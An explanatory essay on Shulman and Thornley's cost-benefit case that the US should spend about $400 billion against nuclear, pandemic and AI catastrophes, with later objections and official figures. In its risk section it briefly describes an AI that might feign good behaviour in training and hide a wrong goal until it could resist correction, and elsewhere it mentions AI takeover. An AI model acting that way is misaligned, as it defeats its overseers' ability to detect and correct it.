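# Shulman and Thornley on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes

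## The ideas the paper started from, up to 2022

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* is a paper by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley on public spending to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the United States spends far too little on all three, even if only Americans alive today count. Their estimates use cost-benefit analysis (CBA), the method US agencies already use to compare a policy's costs and benefits in money. They conclude that longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, should ask governments only for what CBA supports and try to persuade their fellow citizens to want anything beyond that.

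Shulman and Thornley posted a first version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, in March 2023. In the 2024 working paper, Shulman is listed as an advisor to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and Thornley as a member of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. The final version came out in September 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access volume from Oxford University Press edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Shulman and Thornley updated some of the forecasts between versions but kept the same argument.

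### The longtermist argument

Longtermists had called for this kind of spending for years, but for a different reason. Shulman and Thornley set out the best-known argument as three claims: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good in expectation, and a future with more good lives is better, other things equal. "Expected" means averaged over possible futures, weighted by their probability, so even a modest chance that humanity lasts for millions of years makes the expected number enormous. If all three claims hold, extinction would be bad mostly because it would prevent future people from living, and only secondarily because it would kill billions.

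Suppose, for illustration, that the expected number of future people is 10 trillion. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1.9% to 1.8%, adds 10 billion future lives in expectation (10 trillion × 0.001), which is more than the number of people now alive. Anyone who gives those lives the same weight as present ones would have to accept the policy even if it required almost any sacrifice from the present generation. Lowering the chance of extinction by just one in a million would still add 10 million lives in expectation.

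Thornley had helped to defend this way of thinking in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, written with Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. It starts from the size of the possible future population and adds that the date of an event makes no difference to how much it matters morally. Greaves and MacAskill had made the case more fully in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), where they apply it to an individual giving money away, a person choosing a career, and a society deciding how to spend money on any cause. A government drawing up a budget looks much like that last case, so it is natural to read the argument as advice on public spending.

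Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They may care a great deal about how actual people's lives go but see no loss in lives that never begin. Not all longtermists accept the premise either, and some put preventing future suffering ahead of making sure that future people exist. Shulman and Thornley leave the question open. They object that the argument's conclusions are too extreme to guide a democratic government, and they look for a case that doesn't depend on it.

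### Two kinds of catastrophe

Dropping the premise changes which disasters matter most. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take the term "existential catastrophe" from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and use it for an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. A catastrophe is not existential if survivors rebuild, even ten thousand years later, however many people it killed.

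Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the same period at about 0.1%. On his figures, humanity could eventually recover from about 49 of every 50 such wars. Someone who cares mainly about the next million years would therefore see most of the 5% as the risk of a terrible but temporary setback. But many people alive today would die in such a war, and humanity's eventual recovery would not help them.

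An existential catastrophe could also fall short of the 5-billion-death threshold, for example if AI systems permanently took control of the world but left most people alive. But cost-benefit analysis focuses on the number of deaths, because agencies have an established way of putting a money value on preventing them.

### How US agencies value life-saving

American agencies typically value lives by private willingness to pay, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains. They look at what people give up, or say they would give up, for a small cut in their own risk of dying.

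Evidence of how people value reductions in their risk of death comes from surveys, which record their stated preferences, and from their behaviour. People buy bike helmets, smoke alarms and cars with airbags, and employers pay extra for dangerous work such as servicing nuclear reactors or flying new planes. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $700 more, the workers who take it are accepting $700 for that much risk. US agencies rely mainly on such wage studies, while European ones tend to use surveys.

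The value of a statistical life (VSL) follows by division. Imagine 10,000 people who each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death this year, and suppose that each would pay $700 to remove it. Together they would pay $7 million. On average, one of them would have died, so the group is paying $7 million to prevent one death:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $700 ÷ 0.0001 = $7 million.

The $7 million figure is the rate at which people in the example trade money for small changes in their risk of death. None of them has $7 million to spend, and they wouldn't necessarily sell their lives for that sum. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty.

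Agencies also have to compare benefits that arrive at different times, so they reduce future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. At a discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B ÷ (1 + r)^t. A benefit of $1 million ten years from now counts as about $508,000 today at a rate of 7%, and about $744,000 at 3%. Shulman and Thornley report rates of 3% and 7% in the instructions of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations, and rates of 2% and 3% at the Environmental Protection Agency. The usual justification for discounting is that money not spent on a policy could earn a return elsewhere, and that people prefer to have good things sooner.

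Discounting reduces the value of a benefit moderately over a decade but removes almost all of it over centuries. At 3%, a benefit 500 years away shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 million, so an agency that follows the standard procedure will give practically no weight to the populations on which the longtermist argument depends. Greaves and colleagues reject this treatment, at least where lives are at stake, claiming that timing is morally irrelevant. Shulman and Thornley keep the official procedure, so their test is demanding for any policy whose benefits come late.

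CBA also has legal force in the United States. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required agencies to conduct CBA for major regulations and to show that the benefits outweigh the costs. Courts have struck down regulations when agencies gave the results too little attention, citing the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to invalidate "arbitrary" or "capricious" regulations. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court indicated that agencies may not impose regulations whose costs significantly exceed their benefits. Shulman and Thornley can therefore present their proposal as extending a familiar procedure to a neglected subject.

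How familiar cost-benefit analysis is to officials depends on the kind of decision. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), a proposal for reforming OIRA's work, explains that the office reviews the rules agencies put forward but does not evaluate how they set their agendas. Nobody has to run a cost-benefit analysis on a decision to do nothing, and that is often the decision that matters for catastrophic risks. Moreover, the executive orders concern regulations, while much of what Shulman and Thornley recommend is budget spending. So I'm inclined to read the legal record as useful evidence that officials know and trust the method, but not as evidence that any law already pushes them to use it for these decisions.

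### Earlier cost-benefit work on catastrophe

The judge and law professor Richard Posner had applied the same tools to catastrophes almost twenty years earlier. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) focuses on asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. According to *The Harvard Crimson*, he took his value of life from the research on risky jobs and safety purchases described above. In a talk reported by *Reason* magazine, he priced a bioterrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting each life at $7 million and adding $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. On Posner's figures, that spending is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the plague by two in a million.

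The weak point of such calculations is the probability. In *The Big One*, a long review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) goes through the attempts to bound the risk that an accelerator might produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. One laboratory's assessors put the upper bound at 1 in 500,000 a year, or at 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion under other assumptions. With about 6 billion people alive at the time, the highest of these, taken as a probability, means 120,000 expected deaths a year, and the lowest means about one death a century. CBA would recommend very different policies for these two figures. Posner persuaded Parson that all four risks deserved more effort, but Parson thought that Posner had relied on separate, ad hoc arguments and applied his general framework thinly and unevenly.

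Posner's list also shows the book's age. He set aside natural pandemics as too small to count and superintelligent machines as decades away. Of his four main risks, only bioterrorism falls within the three that Shulman and Thornley consider.

Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts, counting the value of all future human lives as a benefit. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), he found that halving the risk over this century would be worth much more than it cost. Shulman and Thornley cite his article as an example of a mistake to avoid, because it combines longtermist benefits with the cost-effectiveness thresholds of ordinary policy analysis, which counts benefits to far fewer people.

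If 10 trillion future lives are at stake, as in the earlier illustration, a project that cuts extinction risk by one in a billion would save 10,000 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, that is worth $70 billion, and a government that accepted this reasoning would have to fund every such project up to that price. Most citizens would refuse to pay for them. Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists who bring proposals to a government should use its method of counting benefits as well as its thresholds.

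The closest earlier position to Shulman and Thornley's was in Baum's *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015). Baum accepts the longtermist case and asks how far action against catastrophic threats needs to rely on it. He points out that many people are not moved by it, citing a 1996 study in which respondents discounted lives saved twenty years later at 25% a year and lives saved a century later at 8%. At those rates, one life saved today counts for as much as about 87 saved in twenty years, or 2,200 saved in a hundred.

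Baum went through eight categories of risk, from pandemics to contact with extraterrestrials, and looked for reasons to act that don't depend on the far future. Almost all the identifiable risk comes from things that could happen soon, so reducing it helps people now alive. Many measures also bring unrelated benefits. Better public health systems, for example, help with ordinary outbreaks. He concluded that a large part of the total risk, probably a large majority, could be reduced without appealing to the far future. He made exceptions for the most burdensome measures, such as giving up whole technologies and building advanced refuges. He did not quantify any of this, and listed quantitative analysis as a task for future research.

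In October 2021, Shulman estimated the value of reducing extinction risk in *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. US agencies were willing to spend up to $4 million to save a life, so the death of every American would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction this century is one in six, as Ord estimated, then reducing that risk by 1% in relative terms is worth up to $2.2 trillion in American lives alone. The episode's summary gave a likely benefit-to-cost ratio of over 1,000 to 1, far higher than the ratios in the later paper.

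This was a rough estimate that left out discounting. If the benefit arrives fifty years from now, $2.2 trillion is worth about $500 billion today at a discount rate of 3% a year, and about $75 billion at 7%. Shulman and Thornley's calculation covers a single decade, so discounting changes it little, and it compares the benefits with an itemised list of measures and their costs.

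## The 2023 calculation: risks, measures, costs and benefits

Shulman and Thornley estimate how likely a global catastrophe is in the next ten years, list measures that would make it less likely, and compare the cost of those measures with the value of the American lives they would save. The figures below come from the 2025 text, which covers the decade to 2035. The 2023 version covered 2023 to 2033, and its figures differed only slightly.

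### The risk over the next decade

No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so the probability of one can't be estimated from the historical record alone. Shulman and Thornley instead consider near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models and trends in technology, and they mostly take their numbers from people who have already weighed such evidence. Their main source is Ord, who puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. The AI figure is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe. They also use his estimate of 5% for a full-scale nuclear war.

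They also give reasons for taking each danger seriously. Nuclear weapons have existed for a single human lifetime, and there have already been many accidents and false alarms. Smoke from burning cities could cool and dry the climate for years and kill most crops. Scientists already modify pathogens to make them more contagious or deadly, pathogens have escaped from laboratories, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents. On AI, they point to systems that learned goals their designers didn't intend. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model kept heading right. A far more capable system with the wrong goal might behave well in training and hide that goal until it could resist correction.

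Other forecasts at the time were roughly similar. The forecasting community Metaculus gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war by 2070, and a 7.6% chance (9.6% in the 2023 version) that an engineered pathogen would cut the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100. Joseph Carlsmith put the existential risk from AI before 2070 at more than 10%, and the median respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment.

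To combine Ord's three estimates, Shulman and Thornley multiply the chances of avoiding each catastrophe:

(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.83.

That leaves a 17% chance of at least one in the next century. If every decade has the same risk x, then 1 − (1 − x)^10 = 0.17, so x is about 1.85%.

By definition, a global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, and the world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. If everyone runs the same risk, an American's chance of dying when a catastrophe happens is at least 5/9. The chance of a catastrophe over the decade is 1.85%, so an American's risk of dying in one is at least 5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03%. About 6.45% of Americans will die of something else in that time (6.88% in the 2023 version), which lowers the average risk to about 1%. Road accidents kill about 41,000 Americans a year, or 0.12% of the population in a decade. The risk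 from catastrophes is about eight times as high, which Shulman and Thornley round to ten.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Whether the three risks are independent makes little difference to the total. If they overlapped completely, so that nuclear wars and engineered pandemics happened only in futures that also had an AI disaster, the total risk would be 10% over the century and about 1.05% over the decade. With no overlap, the risk over the century would be 18%. Shulman and Thornley expect some positive correlation but think that any plausible amount would leave the total nearly unchanged.

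The assumption of a constant rate is more doubtful. Shulman and Thornley concede that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away. Most of the nuclear risk may also come later, if new technology makes countries doubt that they could retaliate after an attack and so gives them a reason to strike first. But they also expect humanity to be better prepared in later decades. It's hard to say how far these considerations cancel out. If the risk this decade were only half what a constant rate implies, it would be a little over 0.9%.

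Treating Ord's AI estimate as a forecast of mass death is harder to defend. His 10% includes AI takeovers that leave most people alive and so fall short of the 5-billion-death threshold. Shulman and Thornley explain why they count a full-scale nuclear war as killing 5 billion people, but they give no similar argument for AI. If only half of the AI catastrophes killed that many, the ten-year risk would fall from 1.85% to about 1.3%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.8%.

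The effect on an American's own risk of death is smaller, because a 5/9 chance of dying is too low for an event that kills everybody. If half of the AI catastrophes cause extinction and the other half kill no one, an American's chance of dying if one happens is 1/2, only slightly less than 5/9.

The nuclear figure has a similar weakness. Shulman and Thornley cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that the famine after a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. Because that is an average, many of the wars it covers could kill fewer than 5 billion. Shulman expects a lower toll, though still in the billions, and some researchers doubt that the smoke would affect the climate so severely. If nuclear war were excluded, the ten-year risk would be about 1.35%. The pandemic figure, however, is too low because it leaves out pandemics that kill 5 billion people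 but from which humanity recovers, which Shulman and Thornley consider a significant possibility.

### The measures and their cost

Shulman and Thornley estimate the combined cost of a suite of measures, and most of the money would go to biosecurity. It would pay for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the viral families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and forensic methods for detecting engineered pathogens and tracing who made them. The suite would also strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, by giving its implementing body more staff and the power to investigate suspected breaches.

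The nuclear measures are mainly matters of diplomacy and military policy. They include reviving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, taking American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, and bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force. Shulman and Thornley admit that experts disagree about what these steps would achieve. For AI, they propose funding research on how to make powerful systems do what people intend, how neural networks work, and which norms and institutions should govern AI development.

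| Item | Basis of the estimate | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | $88.2 billion over five years, requested in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, then doubled | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run | $122.4 billion |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $80 million a year, as Ord recommends | $0.8 billion |
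| Nuclear measures | Upper estimate | $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Upper estimate | $10 billion |
| **Total** | | **$319.6 billion** |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion, which leaves a margin of about a quarter for overruns. About 94% of the itemised cost is for biosecurity. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures but only 3% of the cost. The calculation therefore mostly tests whether the United States should spend about $30 billion a year on biosecurity, roughly ten times what it spent in 2019.

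The observatory makes up 38% of the cost. The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium (2021), in *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*, proposed sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and rivers every day to look for fragments that are becoming exponentially more common. Any virus that spreads through a population should leave such a trace, even one nobody has seen before. A test designed for known pathogens could miss a new one, and an attacker could engineer a weapon to evade such a test.

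The Consortium describes its cost estimates as back-of-the-envelope and gives two designs for a full system. Shulman and Thornley use the larger one, which covers 2,264 watersheds, 1,521 towns and cities, 900 international airports and all 328 US ports of entry. Nearly all of its set-up cost is for about 30,000 sequencing machines at $600,000 each. The smaller design covers fewer watersheds and airports and only cities of more than 100,000 people. It would cost $5.3 billion to set up and then $3 billion a year, or about $35 billion over ten years, which would bring the whole suite down to about $233 billion. The Consortium also expects sequencing to keep getting cheaper, so $122.4 billion looks like a high estimate for this item.

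### The value of the lives saved

Shulman and Thornley expect the suite to lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points (pp). They turn that into money as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by 0.1pp × 5/9, or about 0.055pp.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
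- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

Against a cost of $400 billion, the benefit-cost ratio is 1.6.

Shulman and Thornley chose nearly every input to make the test harder to pass. Both the $7 million and the 7% come from the cautious end of the official ranges, and they report much higher ratios with less cautious inputs. They also suppose that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that all the benefit arrives at the end of the decade. This assumption about timing matters a lot. If costs and benefits were both spread evenly over the ten years, discounting would shrink them equally, and the ratio of $1.27 trillion to the itemised $319.6 billion would be about 4, though that is too generous because new treaties and laboratories take time to have any effect.

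Some of the $646 billion in benefits would go to children born during the decade. Shulman and Thornley use population projections and life expectancies to calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. That share is worth $517 billion (79% and $510 billion in the 2023 version), so the suite passes the cost-benefit test even if benefits to people born later are excluded. Measuring the share in life-years probably understates it, because children born in the meantime have the most years ahead of them and so account for a larger share of the life-years than of the lives.

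### Where the 0.1 percentage points come from

The size of the risk reduction is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley say that a full defence of it would take more detail than a chapter allows, and they offer an illustration instead. They imagine a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ only in the things we are uncertain about. Each possibility is as common among these worlds as it is likely given the evidence. They claim that the suite would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

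The illustration makes the claim easier to judge but adds no evidence, since 0.1pp is the same as 1 in 1,000. On the estimate of 1.85%, about 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds would suffer a global catastrophe this decade without the suite, and the suite has to prevent the catastrophe in one of them.

The $646 billion doesn't depend on the 17% or the 1.85%. Someone could replace all of Ord's estimates and get the same benefit, as long as they still believed the suite would cut the risk by 0.1pp. Doubts about Ord's AI estimate therefore don't change the result directly, but they make that cut harder to believe, because the suite would have to remove a larger share of a lower starting risk. That share is about a twentieth if the risk is 1.85%, a fifth if it is 0.5%, and half if it is 0.2%.

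The suite's benefits would also cover its $400 billion cost if it reduced the risk by only about 0.062pp, or 1 in 1,600, instead of 0.1pp.

### What the calculation leaves out

The $646 billion includes only the benefit to Americans of avoiding events that kill at least 5 billion people. The same measures would also prevent or limit smaller disasters. Preventing a death from famine or an engineered disease might also deserve a higher value than preventing a death on the road. Similarly, the Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have recommended a higher value for reducing cancer risks because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant.

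The calculation's largest omission is the benefit to people outside the United States. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, of which the calculation includes 181,500. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that lowers the risk by this amount and costs $1 trillion. The benefit to Americans is $646 billion, which is too small for the US to pay for the measure alone. But other countries would benefit too, so a coalition could share the cost in a way that leaves each member with more in benefits than it paid.

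### Two cross-checks

Biosecurity makes up most of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley argue that it would be worth the money even if it only prevented pandemics about as bad as COVID-19. They start from an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Harvard Magazine's *Economic damages of pandemic estimated at $16 trillion* (2020) breaks this down into $7.6 trillion in lost output, $4.4 trillion for 625,000 deaths at $7 million each, $2.6 trillion for long-term complications among survivors, and $1.6 trillion for mental health.

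Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2pp is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year. The biosecurity measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they narrowly pass the cost-benefit test. About one pandemic this bad has occurred per century, which suggests a yearly risk of about 1%, and a cut of 0.2pp would remove a fifth of it. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable, but they offer no study to support it. In the main calculation, they need to cut the risk by only a twentieth. However, the starting risk here is based on a real event, although one event in a century is weak evidence for a rate.

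The $16 trillion may be too low, because Cutler and Summers made their projection in the autumn of 2020. IFP, an American think tank, later cited an official estimate of 1.08 million excess deaths. At $7 million each, the deaths beyond their projection would add about $3.2 trillion and raise the value of the 0.2pp cut to about $38 billion a year. However, IFP notes that a fixed value per life suits cases where nobody knows who will die, and that there are now better estimates of the years of life lost. Since most of those who died were old, counting years of life lost instead of deaths would probably bring the figure back down.

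If this argument justifies the biosecurity measures, only the case for spending $20 billion on nuclear and AI measures still depends on forecasts of unprecedented events. At the values used in the main calculation, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 32,000. That is much easier to accept than a reduction of 1 in 1,000, provided that $10 billion is enough for each set of measures.

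The second check values years of life instead of lives. American health researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, meaning a year of life in full health, when they judge whether a treatment is worth funding. The figure dates from the mid-1990s, and Shulman and Thornley point out that adjusting it for inflation and economic growth would take it above $100,000. They calculate that preventing a catastrophe in 2033 would save about 14.6 billion American life-years if every American would otherwise have died. At $100,000 per year:

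0.001 × 14.6 billion × 5/9 × $100,000 ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $412 billion.

The suite also narrowly passes this test. The main calculation gives a higher figure because $7 million per life is about $157,000 per year of life. If only people alive today count, the $412 billion falls to about $330 billion. That is less than the rounded cost of $400 billion but slightly more than the itemised cost of $319.6 billion. At the old threshold of $50,000, the benefit for all Americans is $206 billion and the suite fails, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

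## Objections to the numbers, and how the figures have changed since 2023

Readers of the version Shulman and Thornley posted online in 2023 mostly agreed that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Several doubted that a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 would persuade a government to spend $400 billion. Toby Ord, whose risk estimates the calculation uses, was sympathetic to the argument but didn't think it quite succeeded.

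### Average and marginal spending

Ord's main objection was that cost-benefit analysis applies to each additional piece of spending, while Shulman and Thornley had calculated an average for the whole suite. A government can fund some measures and not others, or only the first few billion dollars of each. If the suite returns $1.60 per dollar on average but its parts vary widely, the weakest parts probably return less than they cost. A government following cost-benefit analysis would leave those parts out and fund a smaller package.

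Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the 0.1pp reduction in risk comes from each measure. Suppose that the AI and nuclear measures account for 0.06pp and biosecurity for 0.04pp. Then the AI and nuclear measures would cost $20 billion and bring benefits of about $390 billion, while the biosecurity measures would cost $300 billion and bring benefits of about $260 billion. The suite as a whole would pass a cost-benefit test, even though 94% of the money would go to biosecurity measures that fail the test on their own.

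Thornley accepted that a more detailed analysis would have to deal with this, especially as some measures make others less useful. He thought it plausible that every measure would pass a cost-benefit test if realistic assumptions replaced the cautious ones. The separate argument from COVID-sized pandemics also supports spending on biosecurity, but it too treats the biosecurity measures as a group, so it can't show that each one is worth funding.

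Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth the cost in isolation. One reason is that paying to prevent the first leaves people poorer, so paying to prevent the next is a greater sacrifice. This matters most when the sums are a large share of national income. Shulman and Thornley's suite would cost the United States less than 0.2% of GDP a year, so the effect on their result should be small.

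### Speculative probabilities and the break-even test

Ord also warned that analysts usually disapprove of speculative estimates when a large funding decision depends on them. Daniel Bressler, a climate economist, had the same worry about regulations, which must get through public comment, review by OIRA in the White House and often a lawsuit. He expected officials and judges to find the probabilities of man-made catastrophes too speculative.

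Thornley replied that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That isn't quite right, because an unbiased estimate is correct on average but can still be too high most of the time. If a risk is probably tiny but has a small chance of being large, the average will be higher than the most likely value. Cost-benefit analysis uses the average, so this correction doesn't undermine Thornley's defence. But that defence gives no reason to believe the estimates are unbiased.

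Bressler proposed break-even analysis, which US guidance on regulation already recommends for benefits that are hard to quantify. Instead of estimating how much a policy lowers the risk, analysts work out how much it would have to lower the risk to cover its cost, and then ask whether a reduction of that size is believable. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a cut of one full percentage point is worth $6.46 trillion to Americans, so

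break-even cut (in pp) = cost ÷ $6.46 trillion.

For the whole $400 billion, this gives the same 0.062pp as before. Each $1 billion has to lower the ten-year risk by about 1.5 in a million, and the formula gives a separate test for each of the largest items:

- The $10 billion for AI safety and governance breaks even at 0.0015pp, or 1 in 65,000. At a constant rate, Ord's 10% for AI is a risk of about 1.05% per decade, so the money would have to remove about 0.15% of that risk.
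- The $122.4 billion observatory breaks even at 0.019pp, or 1 in 5,300. Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics is about 0.3% per decade, and the observatory would have to remove about 6% of it.
- The $176.4 billion for pandemic preparedness breaks even at 0.027pp, or 1 in 3,700, which is about 9% of the same pandemic risk.

The AI spending is by far the easiest to justify. Even someone who thinks Ord's AI estimate is ten times too high would only need to believe that $10 billion of research and governance could remove 1.5% of the risk to support it.

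For the observatory, the answer depends on its size. The smaller design costs about $35 billion and breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.0055pp, or 1 in 18,000. The larger one costs $87 billion more, and monitoring the additional watersheds, towns and airports would have to lower the risk by a further 0.0135pp to justify the extra spending. Most of the benefit of early warning might well come from the big cities and airports that the smaller design already covers. If so, the larger observatory is the kind of spending Ord had in mind, which passes as part of the suite but fails when considered separately.

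These tests leave out smaller pandemics, so they are too strict for the biosecurity measures. They also still require judgment, because nobody has measured how much an observatory reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. An official who distrusts the 0.1pp figure may distrust a claim about 0.019pp just as much.

### How high a ratio governments want

A commenter using the name weeatquince, who had worked in government and then campaigned for better risk policy in the UK, thought a ratio of 1.6 was too low to justify action because policies have overheads, governments often carry out good projects badly, and the public would rather keep its money. The commenter considered 3 to 1 a reasonable bar and 5 to 1 a good case, and by comparison cited a review in which government health programmes returned about 8 to 1.

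Official US guidance sets no such bar. An executive order from 1993 tells agencies to choose the regulations with the greatest net benefits. Under that rule, spending $400 billion to gain $646 billion is better than spending $1 billion to gain $8 billion, if a government can do only one. But most of the suite would be budget spending, which competes with other uses of the same money, so a higher bar is reasonable. On the cautious assumptions, the suite would reach a benefit-cost ratio of 3 to 1 if it lowered the risk by about 0.19 percentage points, a tenth of the decade's total, and 5 to 1 if it lowered the risk by 0.31 points, a sixth of the total.

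The same commenter surveyed the literature and found that additional spending on disaster preparedness may return up to about $10 for every $1. Most of the evidence concerned floods, earthquakes and building codes. One estimate for pandemics was based on $285–430 billion of spending over ten years and a $16 trillion pandemic every fifty years. The return is about $9 for every $1, but only if the spending prevents all the damage.

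Thornley explained that he and Shulman had been testing how cautious they could be while keeping the ratio above 1. Ord saw this as a reason to drop the cautious rounding in future versions, since it made the case look weaker than Shulman and Thornley believed it was. They then added a paragraph with estimates they considered more reasonable. They put the suite's effect at 0.5 percentage points and report a ratio of "over 5", though it works out to about 8. Also raising the value of a statistical life to $11.8 million and lowering the discount rate to 3% gives a ratio of just over 20.

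Shulman and Thornley took the VSL and the discount rate from official guidance, but they give no separate argument for the 0.5pp reduction in risk, which is about 27% of the risk they estimate for the decade. If the suite reduced the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI in the same proportion, the AI measures would have to lower AI risk by about 0.28pp for $10 billion. If the AI measures achieved nothing, the other measures would have to remove more than 60% of the combined risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The cautious version of the calculation remains more persuasive, despite its low benefit-cost ratio, because it is much easier to argue that the suite would remove a twentieth of the risk than a quarter.

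### Smaller countries

Ord pointed out that the argument works less well outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people to benefit, and he thought its government valued a life at about a fifth of the American figure, or £2 million. He concluded that the suite would fail a British test by a factor of "25 or so".

On his figures, the benefits would be 25 times smaller and the ratio would fall from 1.6 to about 0.06. But £2 million, about $2.4 million at the time, is a fifth of the Transportation Department's main figure of $11.8 million, and the ratio of 1.6 uses $7 million. The British value is about a third of that, so the benefits would be about 15 times smaller and the ratio would be 0.11. The British government also discounts at 3.5%, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. Using that rate would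 raise the ratio to about 0.15, but the suite would still fail by a wide margin.

Thornley replied that smaller countries could join a coalition and share the cost. At 7%, the benefit to Britain would be about $44 billion, so Britain could contribute up to 11% of the $400 billion and still gain. Ord doubted that the argument could safely rely on such agreements, because they are notoriously hard to reach even when every party would gain. Thornley cited Cass Sunstein's account of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Cost-benefit analysis suggested that the United States would gain from cutting those chemicals even if it acted alone, and would gain more if others joined.

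The comparison works for measures that already pass a cost-benefit test in the United States, because America could begin alone and invite contributions. It works less well for a measure that no single country would find worth funding, because each country would then need assurance that the others would pay.

### The official inputs in 2026

Since 2023, the official VSL has risen, and the official discount rates have fallen and then gone back up. The Department of Transportation updates the VSL in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for prices and incomes, and the figure is now $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. With that figure and the other cautious assumptions, the suite has a benefit-cost ratio of 3.3 and breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, or 1 in 3,300.

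Most of that increase comes from using the department's main value instead of the bottom of its range. The main value has risen by 20% since 2021. If the $7 million had risen by the same share, it would be $8.4 million and the ratio would be 1.9. The suite's costs have also risen with prices, so the real improvement is even smaller.

In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office to which OIRA belongs, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. Bergeson and Hutton, writing for a law firm, report that the revision set a single default discount rate of 2%, replacing the 3% and 7% that agencies had used since 2003. OMB withdrew the revision in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 circular, as Febrizio, Hay and Xie report in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

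Circular A-94 matters more for the suite because it covers federal spending programmes. In April 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, revoked the 2023 version in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* and restored the 1992 version, which has a standard discount rate of 7%. As a result, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had to raise the rate it uses for projects such as flood protection from 3.1% to 7%, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects*. The increase reduces the present value of a benefit ten years away by almost a third.

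In March 2026, the Office of Management and Budget's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* updated some of the circular's other rates, but these don't apply to cost-benefit analysis of regulations or public investment. For a spending programme like Shulman and Thornley's, their cautious 7% is now the standard rate.

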